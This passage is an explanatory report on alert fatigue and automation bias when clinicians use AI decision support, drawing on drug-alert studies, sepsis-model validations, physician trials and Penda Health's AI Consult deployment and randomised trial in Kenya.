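Alert fatigue can make a pharmacist less likely to catch a flagged error, so a hospital that flags more answers may correct fewer errors. The cost rule for setting a threshold does not account for this because it treats the chance of catching a flagged error as a fixed number, such as one in two.

Most of the evidence comes from older hospital software that warns about drug orders or sick patients, not about an AI assistant's answers. The findings probably carry over to some extent, because with either kind of alert a busy person has to decide within seconds whether to stop and look.

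### Why people stop responding

People respond less to an alarm once they learn that it is usually false. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes this as well established in research on alarms and suggests that it may reflect probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. In the earlier example, about 30% of the 135 daily alerts are right. A pharmacist who checked a random 30% of the alerts would find about 12 of the 40 flagged errors. If a better assistant brought the share of correct alerts down to 7.5%, a pharmacist who checked only 7.5% of them would find fewer than one of the 8 flagged errors a day.

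Hospital staff sometimes turn alarms off or stop relying on them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them found mostly negative effects. In some cases, staff turned the alarms off because earlier ones had worn out the nurses. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. A survey that measures only fatigue could therefore fail to detect that an alert system is useless.

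The number of alerts also seems to matter. Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. The number of patients they saw made no difference, so general busyness doesn't seem to be the cause. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

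Other findings on alert volume are less clear. An influential 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed. In the New York data, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, perhaps because their patients took more medicines and differed in other ways. These comparisons were between different clinicians, so they can't show what would happen if a hospital sent the same clinician fewer alerts.

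Repetition has somewhat better support as a reason clinicians dismiss alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The acceptance rate for reminders was 10% lower for every increase of five percentage points in the share that were repeats. But clinicians may also dismiss a repeat because they had a good reason to dismiss the first alert and nothing has changed.

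Ancker and colleagues found little sign that alerts lose their effect merely by becoming familiar. They followed six new reminders for at least six months, and only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. Many of those patients may have had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. But another study they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

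When real problems are very rare, people get little practice at recognising them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from a network security team where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, an analyst who reviewed 100 alerts a day would see a real one about once every 100 days. According to the paper, analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts or skimming for the most severe ones, which creates gaps that attackers can exploit.

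The hospital's alerts are right far more often, but long runs of false ones can still occur. If alerts are independent and 7.5% of them are right, the chance that the next 20 are all false is 21% (0.925²⁰). That chance falls below 0.1% if 30% of alerts are right.

### How often clinicians override drug alerts

The 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, meaning they dismissed the alert and went ahead with the order. Some later figures are near or above the top of that range. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software raised an average of 3.23 alerts for each drug ordered for inpatients. The New York clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of their drug alerts.

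Clinicians can override far fewer alerts when the least important ones have been removed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the alerts had been screened to minimize unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Acceptance can also vary by recipient. In New York, nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug alert, possibly because they have less training in pharmacology, but they still accepted only 0.9%.

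An override can be the right decision. The Harvard study picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and reviewed eight overrides from each. Of these 496 overrides, 338 (68%) were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. If the same proportion held for all the clinicians, about one alert in five would have led to an inappropriate override (0.6 × 0.32), but the clinicians who override most may not be typical. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) set out to review both how common overrides were and whether they were appropriate.

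The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of fatigue. With the example monitor, a pharmacist who judged every alert perfectly would override the 95 false alarms, which is 70% of all alerts. A pharmacist who dismissed 70% of alerts at random would have the same override rate but let through 28 of the 40 flagged errors. If only 7.5% of alerts were right, even perfect judgment would produce an override rate of 92.5%. A hospital has to review a sample of overrides to find out whether they were justified.

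### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but outside evaluations later found that it often performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites an evaluation on hospital inpatients in which the alerts caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of alerts were right, which left doctors with many false alarms to dismiss.

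Results varied widely between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published AUROCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. TechTarget reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from a later meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

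Even with that improvement, most alerts were still false. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits would involve sepsis. The alerts would catch 25 of those cases and also flag about 163 patients without sepsis. Staff would have more work if they checked every high score, because the model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours before sepsis began, so staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that did.

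The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, on a scale from 0 to 100. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally and silence repeated alerts. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the model's original version.

### Accepting wrong advice

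Clinicians who dismiss most drug alerts can also accept wrong answers from an AI assistant too easily. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026). The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases.

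Doctors who received suggestions with no planted errors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors didn't have to use the suggestions, but about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

The comparison group also had AI advice, so the 14 points combine the loss of good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. The trial can't show whether the flawed suggestions left doctors worse off than having no AI. But in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy well below what they achieved without help.

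*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with a larger effect, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Real products are probably wrong less often, so radiologists would have fewer errors to accept but also less reason to stay alert.

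Some evidence from real care also shows that some people obey false alerts, even where most alerts are dismissed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and another in which erroneous alerts during prescribing increased the total number of prescribing errors.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial in which researchers checked whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. Software could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply adopting its text, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a wrong assessment.

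People may ignore alerts and accept wrong answers because each is the quickest response. Dismissing a drug alert lets a doctor complete an order they have already decided on, and accepting a suggested diagnosis saves them the work of reaching their own. If this is right, it will be hard to get people to act on a low-confidence notice, because they would have to do the work that the answer was meant to save them.

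### When no alert appears

A pharmacist who usually sees a notice beside doubtful doses may assume that a dose without one is safe. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on displayed confidence. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge from short profiles whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the other groups received suggestions from a model that was right on 32 of the 40 profiles.

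Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the model's overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in that suggestion, or its accuracy on similar people. The researchers chose the eight wrong suggestions so that the model's confidence was low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. The table gives the average scores and the odds of following a suggestion, relative to people who saw the suggestion alone. The odds are the chance of following a suggestion divided by the chance of not following it.

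| Information shown | Score | Right suggestions | Wrong, low confidence | Wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| With confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| With accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

When people saw the model's confidence, they rejected more of its low-confidence errors but accepted more of its high-confidence ones. These effects roughly cancelled out across all eight wrong suggestions, so the display did little to reduce the total number of errors people accepted. Scores rose mainly because people followed correct suggestions more often.

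A hospital could get a similar result from alerts. Suppose a pharmacist would accept 80% of the assistant's wrong doses without a monitor, and that an alert changes the odds of acceptance as much as low confidence did in this experiment, and the lack of an alert as much as high confidence did. The pharmacist would then accept about 71% of the wrong doses that have an alert and 92% of those that don't. If the monitor flagged 40 wrong doses a day and missed 10, the pharmacist would accept about 38 of the 50, compared with 40 without the monitor. If the monitor caught less than about 56% of wrong doses, the pharmacist would accept more of them than without it.

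This calculation is only a rough guide, because the participants were guessing incomes rather than checking doses, and seeing no alert may reassure people less than seeing a high confidence score. But it gives hospitals a reason to measure what happens to unflagged answers as well as flagged ones.

### Ways of showing doubt

Telling people a model's overall accuracy seems to do little. In the income experiment, the group that saw it scored 79.6%, and the difference between this group and the one without AI could easily be due to chance. This makes sense, because people can't tell from an overall accuracy of 80% which suggestions to reject.

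*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by several of the same researchers, applies these results to doctors. It recommends showing how well a system has done on similar past cases and says this is especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The original data support that advice less strongly. Showing plain confidence produced a slightly higher score than showing accuracy on similar cases. When the model was confident but wrong, people shown its accuracy on similar cases followed it more often than people shown no such information. They followed it less often than people shown plain confidence, but this difference could also be due to chance.

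Confidence signals for each case helped doctors in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a confidence score and traffic light for each suggestion. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

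According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models from different companies each rate their confidence in the suggestion, and software averages the ratings to set the light's colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even a green light comes with a standard safety warning, which may limit the false reassurance found in the income experiment. Kenyan clinics used a similar colour scheme with real patients (see the next section).

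The doctors saw the overall accuracy and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The income experiment suggests that the light produced most of the effect. The planted errors may also have been easier for the three models to detect than mistakes ChatGPT would make by itself, especially mistakes that all the models share.

An assistant can also express doubt in its wording, for example by writing "I am not certain about the interval". Neither the income experiment nor the traffic-light trial tested this, and people and models often attach different probabilities to such words. Listing possible diagnoses can also show that the answer is uncertain, but in an experiment described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, such lists made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. The 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with advice in different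 formats, and step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most.

Step-by-step reasoning may help because a radiologist can check each step against the scan. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which explanations failed to reduce automation bias and sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. So when a dose is doubtful, a notice that points to something the pharmacist can check, such as the patient's kidney function, seems safer than one that adds a hedge or a general explanation.

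### What reduces alert fatigue

Removing irrelevant alerts is the simplest remedy. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed such alerts. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists paying more attention. Suppose they had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode. If they treated the remaining 500 as before, they would override 430 of them, or 86%. They would still save the time they had spent on the removed alerts.

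Suppressing repeats could remove a quarter to a third of the alerts in a system like the one in New York. After clinicians there overrode a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year, so hiding those repeats would lose almost nothing. They accepted about 42% of repeats when they had accepted the first alert. The pattern was weaker for reminders, with clinicians accepting 12% of repeats after an override and 48% after an acceptance. A hospital should therefore start by silencing repeats of alerts that clinicians have overridden.

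Any rule that suppresses alerts also needs an exception for new information. If a pharmacist dismisses a warning about enoxaparin in the morning and a blood test shows failing kidneys in the afternoon, the software should raise the alert again. Wong and colleagues simulated a simpler rule for sepsis alerts, in which each alert silences further ones for eight hours. Such a rule could prevent staff from being alerted when a patient gets worse.

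Better timing may also help. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened the chart for another reason. A notice beside the dose at least appears while the pharmacist is thinking about it.

Alerts can be sorted into severity tiers so that only the most dangerous problems interrupt the user. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital whose software distinguished drug combinations that doctors should usually avoid from those they should never prescribe. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reviewed severity tiers, mandatory reasons for overriding severe alerts,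 and software that learns which alerts to suppress. It found that each was feasible in single-site studies, which are weaker evidence than a trial across several hospitals.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested ways of ranking cybersecurity alerts on eight datasets in which they knew which alerts came from attacks. Ranking alerts by the severity level of the rule that raised them gave an average AUROC of 0.72, but the results were nearly perfect on two datasets and close to chance on three. A severity label mainly reflects how bad an attack would be, not how likely the alert is to be true. A hospital needs to estimate both, because the cost rule multiplies the chance of an error by the harm it would do.

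Uetz and colleagues also tested risk-based alerting, which combines weak signals. A crashing document reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be harmless, but all three on one computer within a day could mean someone has broken in. The usual version raises a single alert when the combined risk passes a threshold. The researchers instead scored every original alert on five features, including how many alerts the same computer had produced around the same time and how many different kinds there were.

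The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.92 on datasets that the researchers hadn't used to set its weights. The variety of alerts was the most useful single feature, with an AUROC of 0.87. An alert's rarity and its recurrence at regular intervals did no better than chance overall.

With an alert budget, a team decides how many alerts it can review properly and reviews only that many, taking the highest-ranked ones. This is more practical when the ranking is good. The table shows what would happen if analysts reviewed the top 10% of alerts in the two datasets where attacks were rarest.

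| Dataset | All alerts | Real alerts | Real alerts found by severity | Real alerts found by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 9,186 | 44 | 28.6 | 43 |
| DEDALE Sigma | 1,819 | 51 | 7.7 | 50 |

With the combined score, analysts could skip 90% of the alerts and miss only one real alert in each dataset. Even so, only 43 of the about 919 alerts they reviewed in the AIT-ADS dataset (4.7%) would be real, though that is ten times the share among all alerts. If a faulty update doubled the assistant's errors, a hospital with a fixed review budget of 50 answers a day would still review only 50, so it should let alerts about the most dangerous drugs exceed the limit.

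These results are promising, but Uetz and colleagues measured the ranking, not how analysts responded to it. Only one of the eight datasets contained normal activity from a real company, and its attack was simulated. Ndichu and colleagues likewise found that few studies of AI tools for screening security alerts took place in working security teams.

The combined score also used alerts that came after the one it was ranking, so an alert couldn't be ranked until about half an hour after it appeared. When the software used only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone. Most of the drop came from four recordings that lasted less than two hours. On the four longer recordings, which are closer to normal use, the average was 0.89, compared with 0.71 for severity. A pharmacist who is about to approve a dose can't wait half an hour, so a hospital that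 tries this method should test it using only the signals available at that moment.

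## What happened when AI alerts were used in Kenyan clinics?

The best-documented case of language-model alerts in live patient care is at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult software sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes and rates how serious each one is.

AI Consult checks the clinician's work and doesn't measure the model's confidence. GPT-4o sets each alert's colour by applying written instructions about severity. The Kenyan results are therefore good evidence about running alerts and getting people to act on them, but not about how well low-confidence notices work.

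Most patients at Penda see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

### The first version

In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button in the patient's electronic record to ask for help. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. The panel considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), and in 67 of these (58%) the advice appeared at least partly in the final notes. The paper reports that the uptake of beneficial advice was only 22%.

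The comparison probably makes clinicians look worse than they were. The 22% seems to be the 118 consultations in which the advice reduced a risk divided by the 547 in which the original notes contained a risk, so it measures something different from the 58%. In most of the cases that reviewers rated as major safety concerns, the model had also left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the notes. When such a mistake appears in the final notes, the clinician may simply have left it there.

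### How the alerts work

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025. The software now calls the model automatically whenever a clinician finishes typing in the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines section of the record and moves on. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

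| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician gets |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

In one case, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, a drug for certain bacteria and parasites, to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The stool test had found no parasites. The clinician received a red alert that the drug wasn't needed and removed it.

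Penda first tried calling the model only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Calling the model after each part of the record lets the clinician change the plan before explaining it.

The green tick was added later. Before that, clinicians whose notes had no problems kept waiting in case an alert was coming. The tick shows them that the check has finished.

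Testing also exposed a loop of repeated pop-ups. A red alert about the patient's complaint could appear while the clinician was still typing the clinical notes. When the clinician clicked to acknowledge it, the software treated the click as a sign that the notes were finished and sent the half-written notes to the model. This could produce another red alert, and acknowledging that one could start the process again. Engineers fixed the loop by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a call to the model.

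When clinicians began using the software with patients, the many simultaneous calls to the model slowed its responses, so feedback no longer arrived in near-real time. Penda's staff discovered this by watching clinicians work at every clinic. After engineers rewrote parts of the code, responses took less than three seconds on average. Speed was also one reason Penda used GPT-4o instead of a reasoning model. The retrieval test for unanimous answers described earlier would be far too slow for this design.

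### Setting the threshold with examples

AI Consult's prompt defines green, yellow and red without a numerical threshold, and includes example cases of each colour for each part of the visit. Penda adjusts how readily each colour appears by changing these definitions and examples. For instance, it added examples in which missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, lead to a red alert, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

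Other changes made the alerts less strict. Early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling all of them would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians took notes. The software also raised alerts when a child's blood pressure was missing, although Penda doesn't routinely measure it in children, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

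With this method, a doctor with no statistical training can read the examples and correct them, but nobody can calculate from the wording how many errors the alerts will miss. A new model might also apply the same examples differently. A hospital that copies this method should therefore run each new prompt on a set of checked records before clinicians get its alerts.

### Shadow mode and visits left in red

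From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at 15 clinics access to the alerts. For the other half, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, logging its results without showing them. This let Penda compare the alerts one group received with those the other group would have received.

The main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response about at least one part of the visit was red. In the metronidazole case, removing the drug makes the software call the model again, and the new response will probably be green or yellow. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but keeps the drug, the visit is left in red. A high rate could mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them, or read them and disagreed.

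The share of visits left in red started at 35% to 40% in both groups, and it was only slightly lower with the alerts during the first month. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found that they were mostly good, so clinicians weren't leaving visits in red mainly because the advice was bad. Part of the problem was that responses were slow and alerts didn't always appear. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when the advice came too late to use. Without shadow mode, Penda wouldn't have known that the rate was almost the same for clinicians who received no alerts.

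In March, Penda began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the alerts, and clinical leaders discussed cases in which an alert had improved care. Each clinician also received their own left-in-red rate and its decile among their peers. Many were surprised by how they compared.

The rate then fell to 20% in the group with alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Coaching probably caused much of the drop, but Penda had also fixed technical problems, and the study can't separate the two effects. The clinicians who left the most visits in red improved at first and then got worse again, so peer comparison didn't work for everyone.

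Clinicians with alerts also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the AI's first response to at least one part of the visit was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians without alerts. Even at 35%, a clinician who sees five patients an hour would be interrupted by a red alert in nearly two of those visits.

These rates can fall without any improvement in care, because clinicians can clear alerts by writing more in their notes. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with alerts and 490 without. Some of the extra detail was surely useful, but a hospital that ranks staff by their left-in-red rate gives them a reason to add detail just to clear alerts. The hospital needs a separate measure of whether patients are getting better care.

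### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues asked 108 doctors to rate 5,666 of the visits using the notes. The doctors did not know which clinicians had received alerts. The table covers visits from March onwards. The approximate error rates are inferred from the study's published figures.

| Kind of error | Without alerts | With alerts | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
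| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

In the first month, clinicians with alerts left almost as many visits in red as those without, and they made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that the alerts help only if clinicians act on them.

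The study reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. The study lists 20,589 visits for the group with alerts, while OpenAI's account lists 20,859, so someone probably swapped two digits. The error is too small to affect the results.

The ratings have more serious limitations. The doctors judged only the notes, so a clinician who gave the same care but recorded it more fully could get a better rating. This matters most for history and examination, where errors fell the most. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. The reduction in testing errors was also no longer statistically significant after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics.

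The ratings can also be used to check the colours. This table shows the share of visits with each kind of error, grouped by the colour of the model's last response about that part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The alert colours distinguished better treatment from worse quite well, but they were no use for judging tests. A third of the visits with a green result for treatment still had a treatment error, so a green tick was weak reassurance.

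The alerts took time to deal with, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with them compared with 13.0 minutes without. When Penda called patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the group with alerts and 4.3% of those in the group without said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The raters did not know which group each visit came from, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have biased the results. That involvement is still a good reason to give more weight to the later trial.

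### Two deaths

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The model had issued several red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs, but the clinician was in the shadow-mode group and never received the alerts.

The other patient who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The clinician was in the group with alerts, and the model had recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. This happened in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen and Penda wasn't yet recording acknowledgements, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts. Penda's reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts.

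Two cases are too few to estimate how many lives the alerts might save, but the first death shows a danger of shadow mode. A hospital can reasonably hide alerts until it knows whether they are any good, but it could have a senior clinician read the most serious ones as they arrive. This would make the groups harder to compare, which seems acceptable when a patient may be in immediate danger.

In three other reports from the group with alerts, the model failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of them, the patient received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. No report described harm caused by the model's advice.

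### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a smaller but more rigorous test of whether patients benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the alerts and enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building AI Consult, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

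The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted, without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with alerts and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with alerts (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). But the interval includes 1 (no difference), so the trial didn't show that the alerts reduced failures.

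The clinicians' records did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with alerts, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Unlike in the 2025 study, visits took about the same time in both groups, with a median of 11 minutes. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

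The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with alerts, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower, so news reports can give opposite impressions depending on which figure they use. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave only the raw percentages.

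The likely explanation is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. The researchers randomised clinical officers instead of patients, and some clinics had far more patients in one group than the other. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the group with alerts and 401 were in the group without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics where most patients were in the group with alerts, that group's overall failure rate can be higher even if the alerts help at every clinic.

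This example with invented numbers shows how that can happen.

| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 failures in 1,000 patients (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

At each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with alerts. The overall failure rate is higher with alerts because most of the patients with alerts went to the clinic with more failures. An adjusted analysis avoids this problem by comparing patients within each clinic.

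Differences between clinical officers could have a similar effect. If one busy officer in the group with alerts had many failures, the group's raw failure rate would rise a lot, but the adjusted result would change less because it accounts for differences between officers. The paper doesn't explain the reversal or give failure rates for each clinic, so readers can't tell how much each factor contributed.

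The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for these imbalances. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but this is uncertain, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the alerts. This is weaker support than it sounds, because clinics averaged only about 12 failures each and the statistical model pulls uncertain clinic estimates towards the overall result.

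### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 and mostly so in 424, a total of 91.8%. It rated the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 (4.2%) and neutral in the other 40. The panel then judged whether each clinician was justified in following or not following the advice.

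| Clinician's response | Alerts | Decision justified | Decision not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

The panel disagreed with 71.6% of the decisions, but in most of these cases the clinician had followed part of the advice. For example, a clinician might have stopped an unnecessary drug but not added a suggested note about follow-up, and the harm could be small. The 214 alerts that clinicians wrongly ignored altogether, about a fifth of all the red alerts reviewed, are more worrying.

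Only 18 of the 232 complete refusals of AI Consult's advice (8%) were justified. In the Harvard study of drug-interaction alerts described earlier, reviewers considered 68% of overrides appropriate. The reviewers and standards differed, but the results suggest that AI Consult's main problem was that clinicians didn't follow good advice, while clinicians were often right to dismiss older drug alerts.

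The counts in the paper's diagram imply that clinicians at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations (60%), compared with 712 of the 918 good ones (78%). A confidence signal for each alert might have caught some of the 42, but AI Consult doesn't compute one.

The 91.8% is not a positive predictive value, because advice can be safe and appropriate without being important, as with a request to record a detail that wouldn't change the treatment. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses AI Consult, told NPR that its recommendations were helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. The review also covered only red alerts, so it didn't measure how many serious errors the model missed.

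### Why better records didn't lead to clearly better outcomes

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners chose a sample size that could detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The failure rate without alerts was 2.0%, as they had assumed, although the paper partly attributes the problem to a lower rate than expected. The bigger problem was that the planners expected alerts to halve the rate. If alerts reduced failures by 13%, the proportion by which treatment errors fell in the 2025 study, a trial of this size would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding a significant difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

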